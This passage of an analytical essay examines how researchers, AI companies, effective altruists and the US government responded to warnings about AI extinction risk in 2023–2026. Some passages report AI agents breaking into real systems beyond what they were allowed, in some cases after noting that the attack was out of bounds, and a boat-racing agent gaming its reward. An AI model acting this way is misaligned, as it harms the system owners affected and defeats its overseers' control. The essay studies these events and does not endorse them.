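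The incidents are more direct evidence of a different danger, which is that people will misuse AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, fears people who use AI to oppress and kill others more than he fears AI itself. This worry doesn't require a theory about machine goals, because agents that can break into a company unprompted can presumably also do it when a criminal asks.

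The incidents should make a careful person somewhat more inclined to believe that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. Suppose such a break-in had a 90% chance of happening by now if the risk is serious, and a 30% chance if it is not, because careless companies have accidents anyway. The break-in would then triple the odds that the risk is serious. Someone who had put the probability at 1% should raise it to about 3%, and someone who had put it at one in 10 million should raise it to about three in 10 million.

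The break-in is stronger evidence against the reasoning behind Ng's number. His first step relied on AI systems knowing what people want from them. OpenAI's agents knew that the attack was out of bounds, and some of them wrote this down before they joined it.

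## How researchers, AI companies and effective altruists responded

The critics influenced how AI companies and effective altruists talk about existential risk from AI, but it is much harder to find researchers who stopped believing in that risk because of the criticism. Hardly anyone has tried to measure such changes of mind directly, and the best-known attempt measured the opinions of an audience in a concert hall.

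### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, four researchers debated the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* describes the event, at Toronto's Roy Thomson Hall, as sold out. Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google) argued against it.

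LeCun and Mitchell disagreed on many points. Mitchell did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and thought such a machine would understand what people really wanted. LeCun thought superintelligence was possible, though important pieces were missing, and trusted engineers to keep it docile. According to von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping people out, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. Von Wendt, who supports the motion, suspects that Mitchell's flat dismissal helped her partner LeCun by making him look moderate.

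Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then broke down, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. In that vote, 64% supported the motion and 36% opposed it. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because their side gained votes.

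A shift of three points is too small to mean much. It is unknown how many people answered the email. If 500 did, and they were a random sample of the audience, the 95% margin of error would be about four points either way:

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 500) = 0.042

The people who replied may also have differed from those who did not. Munk Debates (2023) reported that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but three percentage points is the net change. More people could have changed their opinions, with switches in opposite directions cancelling out.

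At most, then, LeCun and Mitchell won over a few people in a crowd where almost everyone had claimed to be open to persuasion. Crowds at such events are also unusual and can't stand in for AI researchers. In March 2026, Harvard hosted an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, reports that the median estimate among 89 attendees afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI development went unimpeded.

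### The split among the Turing Award winners

Bengio, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Forlini points out that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the technology's risks.

The split began because Bengio and Hinton changed their minds. Hinton told *The New York Times* in May 2023 that he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Bengio revised his expectations after ChatGPT. In a comment under von Wendt's article, he wrote that he had read a few AI safety papers over about a decade but had only recently started writing about the subject.

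Bengio knew the arguments against worrying about existential risk from AI before he began warning about it. In 2019 he took part in the Facebook exchange in which LeCun compared such discussions to arguing about the sex of angels. Few experts can have heard LeCun's reasons more often, yet Bengio came to disagree with him. LeCun has not moved towards Bengio and Hinton's view after more than three years of their public warnings. They disagree less about when human-level AI will arrive than about whether people will be able to control it.

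### Reactions to Jacob Coxon's warning

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he made claims about both what AI developers believe and how dangerous AI is. Colleagues could confirm their own beliefs much more easily than they could show that those beliefs were correct.

Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks of Anthropic backed Coxon at once. Marks and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to the technology blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was more guarded, but said the moment called for "extreme caution". Support also came from outside the labs. Paul Christiano, who had been head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a meaningful risk of losing control soon, Constantin reported.

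Dario Amodei said in a CNN interview that he mostly agreed with Coxon. Paddo argues that they agreed only about the problem, since Coxon had raised the idea of a temporary ban, while Amodei wanted training to continue at a slower pace.

Some sceptics accepted that Coxon was sincere. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open language models, wrote that many lab employees share Coxon's views, though perhaps not a majority. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026), Lambert puts the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing", but he wants people to debate AI-caused disasters such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. He also argues that people at the labs, especially Anthropic, "operate with a religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

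Lambert's technical objection is that AI will speed up only some parts of AI research. He expects "lossy self-improvement", in which agents become superhuman at mathematics and software while human bottlenecks and AI's weaker intuition and creativity hold back the rest. Suppose that AI does 80% of the work 100 times faster and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of:

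1 / (0.2 + 0.8/100) ≈ 4.8

That is far short of an explosion, and even faster agents would barely help. But a year's research would take about eleven weeks, which could be too fast for safety researchers to keep up with if their own work had not sped up.

Coxon did prepare the launch, which bears on Ben Goertzel's charge of an orchestrated campaign. Lambert reports that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted, and suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to spread the word. According to paddo, sceptics found that the story appeared 18 minutes before the thread. Both writers consider such preparation normal for someone who resigns with a message, and Lambert thinks nobody involved expected it to spread so far.

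Computer security experts mostly discussed the incidents rather than the forecast. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall reports that Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits said the incidents had "generally been security incidents" and that better security might be the more attainable place to start. Dinaburg admitted that alignment looked much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, was less reassuring, saying that 10,000 coordinated agents would eventually find a way through. Hall adds that security experts developed existing defences against human attackers, who need sleep, unlike AI agents.

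Anthropic moved away from the security explanation that summer. In July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It attributed them more to operations than to alignment, as LeCun might have done. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it placed more emphasis on alignment. In Hall's summary of the company's view, the faulty test setups made the break-ins possible, but the models' biased reasoning and recklessness led them to act. Anthropic had an interest in the first explanation because it made its product look safer, so its change of emphasis deserves some weight.

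### Anthropic and the effective altruist label

Anthropic's founders have tried to separate the company from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in March 2025 that she did not identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. Her brother denies being an adherent, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. But Forlini reports that many of the founding staff sympathize with the movement's ideas and have attended its events.

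The movement's critics in industry and academia don't believe the denials. LeCun thinks Dario Amodei is only trying to distance himself from it, and Torres calls him "among the very first EAs". Amodei did sign the Giving What We Can pledge in its early years. The public record cannot show whether he has since changed his mind or has kept the ideas and dropped a name that became a liability after FTX.

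Amodei also criticised "doomerism" in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, by which he meant both the belief that doom is inevitable and quasi-religious thinking about AI's risks. He complained that some of the least sensible people had dominated the discussion in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Aidan Gomez had made a similar complaint about effective altruists in his letter to Cohere's staff.

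Amodei was still worried, and most of the same essay is about AI's dangers. But his view of slowing down changed. In July 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that he got very angry when people called him a doomer who wanted to slow AI down, because his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He told his father's story again at the start of his September 2026 essay, which calls for slowing down. By then he had also written that Anthropic had kept informing the public about risks even when people accused it of hype, doomerism or regulatory capture.

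Amodei gave a practical reason for the change, telling CBS News that the speed of progress was a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*). The critics had given him reasons to dislike the label, but he still adopted the policy associated with it.

### Job-loss warnings and share sales

In May 2026, four months before Coxon resigned, the news agency AFP reported that AI executives were retreating from predictions of mass unemployment while OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. According to eNCA's *AI chiefs walk back job apocalypse warnings*, Sam Altman told a conference in Sydney that there would be no "jobs apocalypse" of the kind some AI companies, including his own, had talked about. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then, and said his "intuitions were just off".

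Amodei softened his position but retracted less. He said that even if AI automated 90% of jobs, people would do the remaining 10% and be vastly more productive. That could still mean enormous job losses, because if people do a tenth of the work, employment will stay the same only if the total amount of work grows tenfold.

AFP also included Jensen Huang, who called it "too lazy" for chief executives to blame layoffs on AI. But Huang had long argued that AI would create as many jobs as it displaced, and Nvidia had been publicly traded since 1999.

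The share sales are a plausible motive for OpenAI and Anthropic, since companies that need broad support from investors have reason not to frighten the public. But the predictions had also been wrong. The European Central Bank and most other economic institutions said that AI had only slightly affected employment so far, so an honest forecaster would have become less confident in May whether or not a share sale was coming.

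The same motive does not easily explain the renewed extinction warnings, because both companies were still preparing to sell shares in September, when Amodei and Altman called for slower development. Forlini reported that LeCun called their talk of AI killing everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". The simplest explanation is that the evidence about jobs was separate from the evidence about extinction. Jobs had survived better than expected, while AI agents had broken out of tests and AI research had sped up.

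A slowdown could still suit a company that is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei proposed to slow the race, Anthropic was winning it, had recently had two profitable quarters in a row, and was boasting of a $30 trillion potential market. Karpf accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the industry to police itself. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's proposal even though both their companies were behind, so they cannot have seen it as simply an attempt to lock in Anthropic's lead.

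Anthropic's prospectus also contained nearly 100 pages of risk factors, some of them about frontier AI, according to TMTPost's *AI安全背后的哲学思想，有效利他主义如何影响硅谷？* (2026). This is weak evidence of sincerity, because shareholders can sue companies that leave out an important risk. Amodei's request on 30 November for legal limits on how fast AI may improve itself is stronger evidence. Anthropic's shares had begun trading eleven days earlier, so he no longer had a share offering to promote, and he now had public shareholders who could lose money from such a law.

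### From defence to self-criticism

After FTX collapsed in 2022, leading effective altruists condemned the fraud and defended the movement's principles. By 2025, some people expected the movement to fade away as a separate AI safety movement grew, while others wanted it to concentrate on older causes such as global health and animal welfare. William MacAskill, its co-founder, wrote that it was "at a crossroads" in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, which began as a memo for a meeting of people who run the movement's organisations.

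MacAskill proposed that effective altruists should try to make the whole transition to artificial general intelligence go well. Besides preventing a loss of control over AI, they would also work on AI's power to persuade people, the danger of a small group using AI to take power, and the welfare of AI systems. He also criticised the "PR mentality" that much of the movement had adopted after FTX. None of this was a concession to company leaders such as Vinod Khosla and LeCun, who wanted effective altruists to have less say over AI.

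Other members no longer called themselves effective altruists. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety. They think effective altruism led them to the right problem but that they have nothing more to learn from it. They also want political alliances too broad for what the post calls a "niche ideology". The post warns that this shift could go too far. Dropping the name could also make the movement's critics more suspicious, since Goertzel's main complaint about Coxon was that Coxon had not presented himself as an effective altruist.

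Williams made the harshest charge in November 2026, arguing that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies to stop them and too open to handing the future to AI. Williams argues that humanists should take the lead instead.

Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to bring about a future filled with happy machines. One kind of utilitarian could reason that if a machine can be happy, and its happiness counts as much as a person's, then a universe with trillions of happy machines contains far more happiness than one with a few billion people. Studying the welfare of AI systems, as MacAskill suggests, does not commit anybody to this view, and most effective altruists who work on extinction are trying to prevent it.

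### Too hostile to AI or too close to it

Industry critics say effective altruists are hostile to AI, while Williams says they are too close to the companies that build it. Both descriptions can fit, for example, researchers who think AI may kill everyone and who join Anthropic because they want somebody careful to build it first. An investor like Khosla sees them as an obstacle because they support rules that would delay new models, while a campaigner for a ban sees them as part of the industry because their work makes Anthropic more successful.

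Even employees who plan to give their money away, and have no selfish motives, can have a reason to hesitate to support a pause in AI development. Suppose an Anthropic employee owns shares worth $20 million and has promised 80% of them to charity. If a pause halved the share price, the charities would lose $8 million. At GiveWell's figure of about $4,100 per life saved, that money could have saved about 1,950 people.

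By the movement's own arithmetic, however, the reason is a weak one. Set against the eight billion people alive today, 1,950 lives correspond to a change in the chance of extinction of:

1,950 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 4 million

Anyone who thought a pause would reduce the risk by more than that should support it despite the loss. Owning the shares is harmful if it biases what people believe about the pause, for example by making it easier to conclude that it would not work or that Anthropic needs to stay ahead. Such bias is plausible but very hard for outsiders to measure.

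The two complaints conflict over whether the movement has brought dangerous AI nearer. Its money and staff helped OpenAI and Anthropic grow, and its campaigners have tried to restrain both companies. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect was larger.

### A position outside both camps

In November 2026 the researchers Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan tried to define a position that neither the people predicting superintelligence nor the defenders of existing institutions had taken. Their chart in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* has two axes. One shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society. The other shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks, such as regulation and slow-moving organisations, between what AI can do and what it changes.

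Many AI executives take AI's potential seriously but ignore the bottlenecks, for example when they predict a century of progress within a few years. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's strongest critics in the same group, because these critics treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe. People in the opposite group want technology to fit existing professions and rules. They understand the bottlenecks well but may resist useful changes, such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

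Kapoor and colleagues take both views seriously. In their example, an enthusiast says superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a sceptic answers that new drugs will still need years of clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the trials but ask how regulators could make testing faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

Narayanan and Kapoor had developed the underlying view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI was a technology rather than something like a separate species. They did not mean that it was unimportant, and they gave electricity and the internet as examples of normal technologies. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explained why it was hard to find a middle ground between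 their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. The 2026 position is not a midpoint either, and averaging Hubinger's 10% with Andrew Ng's one in 10 million would not produce it.

Kapoor and colleagues make claims that people can test. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take recursive self-improvement seriously, but they think most tests of it use tasks whose answers a computer can easily check. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the exercise regularly with newer models, so a run of accepted papers would count against their view.

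The bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues emphasise delay only harm that depends on people adopting AI, and Hugging Face never chose to use the agents that broke into it. Their other main proposal, resilience, partly covers this case because it means preparing society to withstand failures that developers do not prevent. They call resilience the most neglected defence and treat alignment as only one of several defences. Hall reported that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, Trail of Bits and HackerOne, had already signed a letter that OpenAI released in August calling for collective action on cyberdefence. People who agree with LeCun and people who agree with Coxon can both support that kind of work.

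### How far expert opinion moved

AI Impacts' surveys show no sign that the critics persuaded many researchers to worry less. The typical estimate of the risk held steady, and support for safety research grew.

That evidence is indirect. Concern might have risen more without the critiques, and a survey cannot show whether it would have. Severin Field tested whether reading warnings changes experts' minds, but not whether reading criticism of those warnings does. Nobody appears to have followed the same researchers through the disputes of 2023 to 2026 and asked which arguments, if any, had changed their minds.

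Public statements are a poor guide to what lab employees think. Those who think Coxon was wrong have little reason to contradict their colleagues in public, and those who agree with him may fear for their jobs. Published accounts of experts' views can also mislead. Von Wendt at first listed Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10% to 50%. Bengio corrected him, saying that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

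Well-known people who explained why they had changed their minds usually cited events. Hinton and Bengio cited the progress of AI systems, and Amodei cited faster research and the attack on Hugging Face. The critics had the most success on jobs, where Altman adopted a view close to Huang's. But Altman did not credit Huang, and said he had changed his mind because the jobs had not disappeared.

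## How the US government took up the criticism

The critics changed few researchers' minds, but the US government adopted much of their criticism. By September 2026 the president and senior defence officials were repeating charges that investors and technology executives had been making since 2023. David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser in 2025 and co-hosts the technology podcast *All-In*, did more than anyone else to bring those charges into government.

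### Sacks against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Yann LeCun had made a similar accusation two years earlier, but Sacks made his while helping to set government policy.

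He was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, who had published a speech he gave in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) describes a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. With AI, Clark said, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

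One of Clark's reasons was a 2016 experiment at OpenAI, where he and Dario Amodei then worked. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for a high score. The boat found a barrel that gave points and kept circling back to it, hitting walls and catching fire, and never finished the race. Clark saw no real difference between that boat and a language model trained on a reward that only roughly matches being helpful. He added that AI was beginning to write parts of the software used to build its successors.

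Sacks could cite parts of the speech to support his charge. Clark said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", and that people at the labs should tell far more of the public what worried them. But the rules he suggested would make companies like Anthropic publish data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned systems. Such rules seem unlikely to help Anthropic drive out competitors.

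Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025), who had long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He thought the two sides disagreed about the technology itself. Sacks saw gradual improvement in a competitive market, whereas Clark thought AI might learn to improve itself.

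Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and said start-ups were among the company's most important customers. Anthropic had proposed an early version of the revenue threshold that exempts smaller companies from California's SB 53. Amodei named one disagreement with the administration, over a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a bill.

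That vote weakens Sacks's claim about who was responsible for state regulation, since one company's influence can hardly explain the votes of 99 senators. His complaint that start-ups may face a different law in every state is more reasonable, and Amodei also said he would prefer a single national standard.

Sacks had left his White House post by August 2026, when he warned that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licences in many American states and is notorious for its queues. He predicted that approval queues would delay new American models but not Chinese ones. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000, and that China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. But restaurants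 don't need a permit for each new dish, so the comparison doesn't fully answer the worry about queues.

### The quarrel with the Pentagon

The administration's hostility to Anthropic also stems from a dispute that has little to do with extinction. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, a former Uber executive who is the Pentagon's head of research and technology, had helped lead the negotiations. When they failed in February, he called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. President Trump then announced a ban on Anthropic's tools across the government.

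On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. In his statement, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Department of War* reproduces, he accused the company of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong-arm" the military, and called its terms of service "defective altruism". Forlini quotes "sanctimonious rhetoric" alongside the department's September posts, but Hegseth was writing about who decides how the armed forces use AI, and people can object to mass surveillance without knowing anything about effective altruism.

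Anthropic sued, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation in violation of the First Amendment", according to a CNN report quoted in *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026). Two weeks later, Michael told reporters that a second case, in Washington, mattered more and that Anthropic was still a risk.

Other parts of the government had clashed with Anthropic and then reconciled with it. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on the company, which led to the withdrawal of its Fable and Mythos models, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reported that by September Lutnick was calling the dispute a "kerfuffle" and saying that Anthropic was on the government's side again.

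### September 2026

Michael was among the first officials to answer Jacob Coxon. Two days after Coxon resigned, Michael told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about mass unemployment and the end of humanity. He thought the free market and cooperation between companies and the government could deal with the potential harms. According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

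On 14 September, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump published six posts on the subject. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and compared it to climate change and the investigation into his links with Russia. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and called the technology's opponents traitors.

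The campaign against effective altruism began at the same time. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 16 September, an account linked to the department posted a picture of Trump with his fist raised and a caption saying the United States would "NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur, 2026, *P(doom)*). The posts were part of the administration's wider effort to promote AI with memes, which *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) reported the next day.

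Trump's allies then concentrated on Amodei. Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo that was circulating in the White House and reported on it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. In the memo, a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House writes that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser names Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network, and calls the family's connections to it "The Anthropic knot".

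The Amodeis do have connections to effective altruism. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, ran the movement's largest funder. But two Oxford philosophers founded the movement, and Dario Amodei's known part in its early years was signing a pledge to give money away. A senior official gave Curi and Caputo a more personal reason for keeping him away from the president: "Dario's a little too weird".

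Trump left room for some oversight. On 21 September he proposed an "AI Force" and promised to "cherish" AI while also "looking for BAD" (Graham 2026, *Trump floats ‘AI Force’ to boost industry*). Eight days later the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Federal law still had no speed limits on self-improving AI when Amodei asked for them on 30 November.

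### What officials kept

Officials repeated the charge of self-interest, but Trump's version conflicts with Sacks's. Sacks says Anthropic wants regulation because it would remove competitors. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reported that Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both claims could be true if weak rules would help Anthropic and strong ones would ruin it. If so, a request for strong rules would be evidence that Amodei is sincere.

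US officials also kept attacking effective altruism as an ideology, but on different grounds. In 2023, Aidan Gomez had warned about behavior, saying that people who think they alone can save humanity may take extreme actions. The memo criticizes effective altruists' values instead. Its description is partly accurate, since effective altruists do give a great deal to poor people abroad and some worry about shrimp. Whether that is a fault depends on how much a foreigner's life should count, and it has no bearing on whether anyone can control an AI agent.

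Critics have also made the ideological charge against people far outside the movement. In May more than 60 figures loyal to Trump, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a letter asking him to examine and approve the most powerful models before release, which is close to the licensing Sam Altman proposed in 2023. Effective altruists had a role in the origins of Humans First, the group behind the letter, so some of Trump's allies wondered whether it was a front for wealthy donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. The group's origins do not explain why Bannon would sign.

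The US government repeated the argument about competition with China from Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay almost unchanged. Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy" about opposition to AI and data centres was China. The day before, China's minister of state security had published a warning that AI endangered his country, though he was mainly worried about foreign powers using it to threaten social order.

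### What officials dropped

Huang shares Trump's impatience with predictions of doom, but he also wants the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and he wants labs to put far more work into verification and to shut down if they cannot contain their experiments. The September posts contain none of this. The most important omission is cooperation with China, because companies can test their own models without help but cannot negotiate with Beijing. Altman had said that international coordination was where the labs would need the government.

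The government's version of the criticism also left out LeCun's technical argument that language models are a dead end and fool people into believing they are smart. Trump renamed the technology "Super Intelligence", as Croxton (2026) explains in *'Super Intelligence'*. The name conflicts with LeCun's reasons for calm because it makes AI sound more capable than he thinks it is. It is also the usual term for the kind of AI that the warnings are about.

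Critics such as Gomez and Andrew Ng had wanted attention to go to present harms such as fake accounts and medical advice from chatbots. Officials took up their complaint that extinction talk is a distraction, but did not take up these harms. They were also selective in objecting to concentrated power. Sacks argued in August that frontier AI is too powerful to centralise, but Hegseth had demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for the military.

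In practice, the administration sometimes treated the danger as real. Axios described Lutnick's export controls as effectively a licensing system that could spread to other labs. Trump said his government had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. Officials evidently think some models need control and object mostly to anyone else deciding which ones.

### What the polls can show

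Sacks used polling to argue that donors had created Americans' distrust of AI. In November 2025 he cited figures showing that 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States, and blamed "propaganda money" for the difference, Roytburg reported. He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on AI's existential risks to a few donors linked to effective altruism.

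The money is real, but Americans were less positive about AI than Chinese people well before the extinction warnings of 2023. In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the polling company Ipsos asked people whether AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, and 78% agreed in China and 35% in the United States. That gap was about as large as the one Sacks cited, and Americans had since become slightly more positive.

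A more recent poll, by Politico in September 2026, found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. People on the other side have been tempted to read too much into this result. Forlini cites it as a sign that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and asks whether the attacks might give effective altruism its biggest platform yet.

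One poll cannot show growth, and Forlini gives no earlier result for the same question. Forlini also gives no dates, so it is unclear whether Politico's respondents had seen the campaign. The nearest comparison is a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. The two polls worded their questions differently, so they cannot establish a trend, but their results hardly suggest a sudden change.

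Even a clear rise in fear would not mean that the campaign had failed, because fear might have risen further without it. Suppose that 55% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk in August and 63% did later. If Coxon's thread, Amodei's essay and the news about escaped agents would by themselves have raised the figure to 70%, the campaign reduced it by seven points. If the figure would otherwise have stayed at 55%, the campaign raised it by eight.

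The national figure may also be the wrong measure. A president's posts are most likely to move his own supporters, and a shift among Republicans might not show up in the total if Democrats moved the other way. Forlini says the attacks are meant to discredit worry about AI "before it hardens into legislation". The campaign could succeed by making a few Republican senators unwilling to vote for a bill, even if most Americans stayed afraid of AI.
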